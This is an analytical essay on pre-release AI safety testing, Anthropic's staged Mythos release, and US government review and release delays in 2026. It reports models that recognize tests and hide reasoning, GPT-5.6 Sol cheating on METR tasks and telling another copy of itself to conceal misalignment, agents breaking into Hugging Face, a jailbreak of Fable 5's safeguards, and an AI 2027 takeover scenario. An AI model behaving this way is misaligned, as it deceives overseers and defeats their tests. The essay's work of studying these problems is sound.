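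Testing time was also short at Anthropic. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access more than a few weeks before launch is rare. In July 2026, some testers reported that their time had shrunk further, in some cases from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

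| Model or rule | Whose time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | OpenAI and outside experts, including time to change the model | About six months |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators, for most evaluations | At least 20 business days |
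| Unnamed models, July 2026 | Some outside testers | Days instead of weeks |

These figures exaggerate the decline. The six months for GPT-4 cover the whole process, including fixes, while most of the later figures cover only the time outsiders had access. Kahn's 10 hours would have fitted into two working days. Still, people involved in testing o3 described it as less thorough, so differences in what was counted don't explain the whole change.

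Developers seldom publish how much time they allow for safety testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. It also mentions working with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but does not state how many days any of these testers get. OpenAI calls the testing of GPT-5.6 its "most extensive evaluation period yet," but that included large-scale automated testing, which can run many tests in a short time.

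Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows result from a larger problem, which is that companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that refuses a five-day window may get no access at all.

### What takes the time

Charnock and colleagues write that outside testers given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. The testers can run existing tests and basic attacks, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

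One slow part of safety testing is elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do at its best. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Testers therefore try different prompts and software, and ideally fine-tune the model. Deeper access to the model can save some of this time. For example, if testers can see the probability a model gives to each possible next word, they can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without collecting thousands of samples.

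Long agent tasks take time because each step depends on the one before. More computing power lets testers run many attempts at once, but it can't run the steps of a single attempt in parallel. Outside testers, though, often wait because of usage limits. Axios reports that they may share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its limit. A developer could fix that in a day by giving them more capacity.

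Expert red-teaming is easier to speed up by adding people than by adding chips, since 20 experts can work in parallel. But they then learn less from each other's discoveries, and there are few experts in fields such as biological weapons.

New tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying information about unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Evaluators can build such a test before they get access to a model, so the work doesn't have to use up testing time, but they can't prepare a test for an ability nobody expected.

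Repairs are the hardest part of testing to shorten, because nobody can test a new safeguard until it is built. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to make its training infrastructure more secure. Even improving a test can take weeks. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticize its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with it. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the method.

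A longer testing window also has a drawback. Developers often keep changing a model until launch, so evaluators may spend four weeks on a version that differs from the one the public gets. ARC, for example, tested a version of GPT-4 that differed from the one released.

### A test schedule in numbers

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, gives an idea of the work involved. METR used 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. If METR ran each task six times, as it usually does, the evaluation included 1,020 attempts.

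METR's staff did the rest of the work themselves. They read many failed attempts to see whether the model or the task was at fault, and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving those out raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. They also checked for cheating attempts, which would have raised the original estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes if counted as successes. These checks didn't change METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk, but for a model close to a capability threshold, such corrections could decide the result.

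METR's account does not include a calendar, so this schedule is based on assumptions. An average attempt takes two hours. An attempt that uses its whole token budget at 200 tokens a second takes 44 hours. Reviewers read 200 attempts at half an hour each, working eight hours a day. Testers then find a problem that takes the developer five days to fix, and they repeat everything after the fix.

| Step | 10 attempts at once, 2 reviewers | 100 attempts at once, 10 reviewers |
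|---|---|---|
| Run 1,020 attempts | 8.5 days | 1.9 days |
| Review 200 attempts | 6.3 days | 1.3 days |
| Repair the model or its safeguards | 5 days | 5 days |
| Run the tests again | 8.5 days | 1.9 days |
| Review again | 6.3 days | 1.3 days |
| **Total** | **about 35 days** | **about 11 days** |

Ten times the capacity and five times the reviewers would shorten the schedule by about two-thirds. Adding more resources after that helps much less, because the repair takes almost half of the remaining time and each round of runs takes at least as long as its longest attempt.

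In the slower case, a tester with one week of access could not finish the first round of runs. Twenty business days would be enough for one full round, but neither that nor the US government's 30-day review would leave time for a repair and a second round. The faster case would fit into two weeks. A minimum number of days therefore guarantees little unless testers also get enough capacity to use them.

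### When a model recognizes a test

More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct a model that behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model recognizes a share *a* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *t* in those and at rate *r* in the others, which is also its rate in real use. Testers will measure

observed rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r

Suppose a model's true rate of misbehavior is 2%, but it recognizes half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure about 1%. With 100 runs, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true rate, but with 10,000 runs it is only about 0.2 percentage points, so testers would confidently rule out the true rate. They could discard the tests the model recognized only if they knew which ones those were, and a model may not reveal this in its written reasoning.

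Researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra found that it could tell around half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Her account is second-hand, but OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that awareness of testing limits what its alignment results show. Apollo Research raised a similar concern in 2025 about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI also reports that Astra's behavior is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

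GPT-5.6 Sol caused a related problem for capability tests. It cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had evaluated with the same standard software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how to treat those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
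|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Another week of runs on the same tasks would have produced more cheating and the same dispute about how to count it. Spending several weeks closing the loopholes could have helped, and so could using tests that look more like real use. Test awareness and cheating are therefore strong arguments against adding days to repeat existing tests, but much weaker arguments against allowing time to build better ones.

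METR was more worried that further training could make models better at evading a developer's monitoring. It thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't settle this, however long it lasts, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Faults that took longer to find

The best-known case for longer testing comes from GPT-4. According to Windows Central, one person who tested the model told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A review lasting days would have missed them. But this is one anonymous recollection, and the discovery may have depended on having the right expert rather than on two months of effort. In that case, a larger team might have found the same capabilities in the first week.

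Some faults appear only once people use a model for real work. By monitoring its staff's use of its models, OpenAI found incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around restrictions or deceive. In one type of incident, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI caught and shared such incidents, because that suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer of them, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Collecting this kind of evidence takes calendar time, but the developer has to be using the model already.

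That carries its own danger, and so does testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety evaluation, before the public was involved. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is therefore "no longer the important barrier for harm," as Axios reports, and some evaluators want outside testing during training. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A check at that stage can also begin long before there is a launch date to meet.

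## Claude Mythos: months of internal use before public release

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for months while the public could not. The company delayed only the release, saying outsiders might misuse the model. Critics of such delays worry more about what a model does inside the company.

### Which version became public

Anthropic's staff received an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The model had looked so capable during training that Anthropic feared it might damage the company's systems. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use.

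On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a program that gave selected organizations Claude Mythos for defensive security work. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. On June 9, it publicly released a newer model, Claude Fable 5. It also launched Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. When Fable 5 receives a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Organizations that already had Mythos Preview got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. A federal order soon temporarily suspended access to both new models.

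| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Early version of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 partner organizations |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations, once they met security requirements |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The public |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 | Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code |
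| October 6 | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three access levels |

Fable 5 was released to the public 105 days after first internal use. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in that period. In late June, AI Futures Notes counted a delay of four months that was still growing, because its count was for Mythos, which remained restricted.

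### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's cyber capability as the main reason. Without human guidance, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them, skills that could help attackers as well as defenders. It found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn ordinary user access into full control of a computer.

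Anthropic made the decision voluntarily and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require it. The company set no date for a public release and would wait until it had safeguards that reliably blocked the dangerous uses.

Outsiders had little means of judging when Anthropic met that condition. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had robust enough safeguards. One week later, it released Fable 5 and called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release."

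The most likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. In the June 2 post, it had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards are broad, and Anthropic acknowledged that they also catch harmless requests, though they activate in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards for many kinds of request, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic might have been able to release a heavily restricted model sooner, although it says it spent the months in between improving the safeguards.

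### The defenders' head start

The case for giving defenders the model first depends on whether they can fix flaws, and users can install the fixes, before attackers have a similar model. They could not count on having much time. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model, also for a small group. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, the defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

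The release of Fable 5 did not end it, because Fable 5's safeguards cover cybersecurity. The model made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

In an update of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla is the clearest example of a successful head start because its figure is for flaws it fixed. Anthropic did not publish a total for the flaws its partners had fixed.

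Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects. It published these figures for flaws that the model rated high or critical:

| Stage reached by May 22 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
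| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on without a human check, at the maintainers' request. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. The patch count was early, since Anthropic's disclosure policy gives maintainers 90 days before the company publishes a flaw.

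The gap between findings and fixes widened over time. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings of all severities on November 2 and marked 217 as fixed. The ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since VulnCheck's previous count on September 8.

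The 217 fixes are a misleadingly small share of the 37,966 findings because maintainers had not been told about most of those findings. According to the breakdown of published entries in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), maintainers had been told of about 5,100 valid flaws, including those they had fixed, so the fixed share was about 4%. The true share is probably higher, because VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger also omits repairs that partners made to their own code.

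Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It then introduced a scanner that lets maintainers check the findings, which moves that work from Anthropic to volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 cataloged flaws, and doubts that the rest were ever very dangerous. That may be true, but a successful head start would also keep exploitation low. I find it more worrying that the ledger's count of duplicates rose from two to about 1,670 in two months, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. If that explanation is right, attackers could be finding them too.

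The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, withholding it did little to help defenders. Mozilla's result, however, suggests that Mythos improved on at least one earlier Claude model, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. But Anthropic agrees that public models can already find many flaws. Business customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work that fast mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

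Most of the time therefore went into checking and repairing flaws, and a model that is better at finding flaws speeds up that work only partly. Hurrying the repairs is also risky. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency failed in November 2026 while the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. No public evidence connects that flaw to Mythos.

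Anthropic covered part of the cost by committing up to $100 million in usage credits and giving $4 million to open-source security groups. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million fund. The burden also fell on the public, who had to wait for access, and on maintainers, who gave up time.

### The case against delaying only the release

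"Beware delaying public deployment," a post on AI Futures Notes, argues that it would have been best to release Mythos soon after training. In this argument, internal use matters mostly because it shapes the next model. Once a model does all of a company's AI research, its goals largely determine its successor's, so if those goals are wrong or serve only a few people, the decisive damage happens before any public release.

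The author illustrates this with *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which has goals its developers did not intend. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have intervened. The scenario is not evidence that events would go this way.

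A defender of release delays could answer that a company need only refuse to release an unsafe successor. AI Futures Notes gives four reasons to doubt that it could:

- The model may be able to appear safe in tests.
- It may outmaneuver the people deciding on its release.
- Competition between companies or countries may make such a useful model too hard to hold back.
- The model may escape, or somebody may steal it and release it.

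All four depend on a model far more capable than Mythos Preview, though the first has a precedent in models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

If development continues during a release delay, the gap between internal and public models grows. This leaves outsiders ill-informed and concentrates power in a few hands. It also keeps outsiders from using the best models for safety research or for improving public debate and coordination. According to the author, giving a model only to selected partners, as in Glasswing, loses most of the benefits of a public release.

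Mythos supports parts of this argument better than others. The review before internal use took 24 hours, while the public waited 105 days. If the main danger is internal, the longer delay should have come before internal use. But Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, the threshold in its policy, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The author also considered the risk of a global catastrophe from Mythos to be low. The objection is therefore mainly to the precedent and to what the same practice would mean with a stronger model.

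The claim that outsiders understand less is only partly true here. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not releasing commercially. Outsiders could read about the model's abilities and faults from April, six weeks after internal use began. But they could not check most of what Anthropic wrote, and they learned less from reading about the model than they would have from using it.

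People outside the AI Futures group have also raised the concern about power. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that withholding Mythos left a public decision to a few executives. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* whether AI companies should choose who takes part in such security partnerships. Neither concludes that Anthropic should have released the model sooner. Hatheway wants independent testing, which would provide outside scrutiny without giving everyone access.

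### Misuse, rivals and delays to internal use

The author concedes that a release delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because public release also helps people learn about the risks and lets more defenders prepare. The balance may differ by field. In biology, defense is probably harder relative to attack than in cybersecurity, but a model can refuse dangerous requests without hindering defenders much. In cybersecurity, refusals do hinder defenders, which is why Anthropic needed a separate Mythos.

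One could also keep the gap wide permanently, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. The author thinks this might be the best protection against misuse for some years. But it would be expensive and take discipline. If the arrangement ever broke down, the public would get a large jump in capability with little time to adapt.

Anthropic tried to limit how much a public release helps rivals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Fable 5's safeguards also cover distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, and work on frontier models, such as building systems for pretraining. This weakens the objection that release speeds up rivals, but it also weakens the author's own argument. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 in their research, so the gap between internal and public access stays open in the field the author considers most dangerous.

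A release delay could still be worthwhile if it leads to delays in internal use. The author finds this very possible, and asks people who support release delays for that reason to say so. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a small step toward delaying internal use, and waiting periods for internal use became a serious proposal later in 2026. For models nearly able to automate AI research, though, the author would reverse the usual order and have companies release them to the public before using them for that research. Companies would lose a chance to observe a model's behavior internally first, but the author would rather they observe it in lower-stakes work.

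Delaying Mythos's public release makes sense if the main danger is misuse by outsiders, for as long as defenders are still making repairs and attackers have nothing comparable. If the main danger is a model's work on its successor, the delay would have to begin before internal use, which for Mythos meant before February 24. In June, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models very low. It raised that rating to low when it released Fable 5.1 in September, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

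## The US government's 30-day review and the delays of June 2026

Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos, but in June 2026 the US government began to influence release dates directly. It announced a voluntary review that would give it up to 30 days of early access to new models. Within four weeks, it had also forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Neither delay followed the 30-day procedure, which agencies were still designing.

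### What the order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. The order deals mostly with defending computer systems, and only Section 3 concerns the release of AI models. That section gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable a model is in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models."

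The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

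"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum for the government's early access, so a developer could grant two weeks and still take part. The period counts back from the planned release, so a review can overlap with the developer's own final work. If a company hands over a nearly finished model while it is still building the safeguards, the review may not delay the release. But the government then has to test a version that may differ from the final one, as ARC did with GPT-4.

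Section 3 does not require a developer to wait for a favorable result, and it explicitly rules out being read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Legal analysts at Just Security argue that the president would have needed statutory authority to create such a system. But the Commerce Department used its existing export controls ten days later.

### From 90 days to 30

Gold's (2026) *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reports that a May draft of the order, seen by CNN, gave the government 90 days for its review. Industry sources told CNN that many AI companies wanted a shorter review because models were developing so rapidly. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reports that the companies pushed for 14 days.

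Trump planned to sign the order on May 20 but postponed the ceremony hours before it, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. TAG24 cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had called him to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. A meeting of advisers and cabinet officials on June 1 helped push the new version through.

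Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change and describes it as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. By these accounts, the number came from bargaining rather than an estimate of how long testing and repairs would take.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the cut was probably good. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, he wrote that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Ninety days is also nearly twice the median lead of seven weeks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, welcomed the order but told reporters that voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wanted the government to have the power to block unacceptably dangerous releases.

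### Fable 5: withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Late on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's noncitizen staff. As written, the order therefore also restricted internal use.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

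The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

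Anthropic attributed this to the breadth of Fable 5's safeguards. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests, deliberately block many harmless ones as a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon method got past some of the blocks on harmless requests but did not give access to the model's dangerous abilities.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. A few changes came out of the interval:

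- **A new classifier.** It blocks the method in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.
- **Government tests.** Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong.
- **A draft scale for jailbreaks.** Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began to work out how to rate one. The criteria are how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.
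- **Promises about later models.** Anthropic will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and will supply staff and computing power to help test them.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded some of these promises. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity.

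If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did little to protect the public, because an attacker could have got the same help from models that were already available. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the government researchers' favorable verdict comes from Anthropic's own post. On June 12, it may have been unclear how narrow the method was, which could justify a stop of several days to check. It is harder to judge whether 18 days were necessary, because Anthropic's timeline does not say when the classifier was ready or what finally satisfied the department.

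The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a disagreement over the limits on its models in classified military systems. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was specifically aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* quotes him calling it "simply cartoonish."

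### GPT-5.6: about 20 customers for 13 days

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release. But according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 companies.

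The limited preview began on June 26. Altman wrote that day that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The public had to wait 13 days, until July 9. Steptoe notes that the list of participants was not public and that other companies could not apply to join. OpenAI's account is milder than Axios'. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company started with a small group at the government's request and shared the participants' names with officials.

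The restriction covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI said Terra was about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already public, and cost half as much, so delaying Terra mostly kept a price cut from customers. But there was some reason to include the smaller versions, because OpenAI found that all three became much better at exploiting software flaws when they had more time to reason.

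OpenAI wanted to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. The system could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and OpenAI expected some false alarms. Outside experts also continued to attack the safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the administration approved the wide release after further tests and meetings. Altman told CNBC on July 9 that OpenAI had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) suggests that the talks had practical results.

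It is difficult to tell how much of the safety work took place in those 13 days. On June 26, OpenAI said it had spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or roughly 1,000 chips running for a month, on automated attacks against its own safeguards. IT Brief UK reported about the same total when GPT-5.6 became public, so nearly all of this work came before the preview. OpenAI also gave the same main finding on cybersecurity on both dates, that GPT-5.6 stayed below "Critical," the highest level of danger in its own rules.

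The preview could show how the safeguards performed in real work, but it was much less suited to finding jailbreaks, because 20 selected companies have little reason to try them. It also gave defenders only a short head start, about as long as maintainers took on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found.

### What each side wanted

The government's concern was cybersecurity. The administration argued in the order that advanced AI strengthens the country but also creates new national security problems. The trusted partners were meant to include operators of critical infrastructure. The case for early access is that the government knows about threats and weaknesses it can't disclose to a developer, and it can test a model against them and start repairs before the model spreads.

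OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning. It acknowledged that benchmarks can't cover every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it opposed a permanent role for the government in deciding who gets access, writing that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. In a memo to employees, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model." The company went along with it because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

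Ball made a broader objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He argued that the voluntary program had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. A developer that doesn't know the requirements can't shorten a delay by preparing for it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also sees a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it argues that OpenAI's consent was hardly voluntary, because the company had just watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market. The two events were only two weeks apart, which supports this argument. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable order, so fear of the same treatment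 can't be the whole explanation.

### The framework after June

The administration reportedly finalized the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but did not publish it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same on October 13. His open questions included which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

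The government has good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a published list of dangerous tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. But it can still publish the review procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could classify the benchmarks but publish a threshold in computing power or capability, so developers would know whether a review applied to them. Outsiders also need a published procedure to check whether the government keeps to 30 days.

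The administration has a separate voluntary accord with leading AI companies. At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines apply to the companies' internal controls, not to releases.

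### What a delay costs the developer

Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), also made an economic argument against delays. A frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and the developer earns back much of that cost in the few months after release, while the model is still at the frontier. Competitors then match it and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the profitable period.

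He added that companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve only the 100 or so companies the government might approve. This point is about lasting limits on who can buy. A 13-day restriction would hardly change the economics of a data center that runs for years, unless investors expected more restrictions to follow.

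The first point can be put into numbers. Suppose a developer would lead for L days if nobody waited. If its own release is *a* days late and its closest rival's is *b* days late, then

days in the lead = L − a + b

With a lead of 49 days, the median since early 2024, the result depends heavily on whether the rival waits too:

| Developer's delay | Rival's delay | Days in the lead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
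| None | None | 49 | – |
| 13 days | None | 36 | −27% |
| 30 days | None | 19 | −61% |
| 13 days | 13 days | 49 | None |
| 30 days | 30 days | 49 | None |
| 13 days | 30 days | 66 | +35% |

The calculation assumes that the new model would take the lead on its release day, that the rival does not change its plans in response, and that the developer does not use the wait to improve the model. It also leaves out sales to the few customers who get early access. If the profitable period lasted 90 days, which may be closer to what Ball had in mind, a 13-day delay would remove only 14% of it, assuming rivals did not change their plans.

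A lead on a capability index is also different from revenue, because sales depend partly on price, speed and existing contracts, which the index doesn't measure. GPT-5.6 never held the top score on the ECI, because Fable 5 was ahead of it, so OpenAI lost no lead on that index through the delay. But for 13 days the company could not sell most customers a model that was cheaper than GPT-5.5 and about as good.

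Even for a model that does lead, 27% fewer days in the lead need not mean 27% less revenue. If sales grew steadily from zero throughout the lead, total revenue would rise with the square of the lead's length, and the loss would be 46%, since 1 − (36/49)² ≈ 0.46. If most customers switched in the first week and stayed after rivals caught up, the loss would be far smaller. Some customers would buy later. Others would keep paying for the developer's older models, as they could with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the company would lose only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Calculating the loss in dollars would require daily sales for each model and an estimate of what they would have been without the delay.

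Withdrawing a model can do more harm than launching it late. Anthropic's customers had Fable 5 for three days before they lost access. They had to move their work to another model and then decide whether to trust that Fable 5 would not be withdrawn again. Fable 5 had the highest ECI score until early September, about 12 weeks after its launch, and it was unavailable for 19 days, a little under a quarter of that time.

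### One company or all of them

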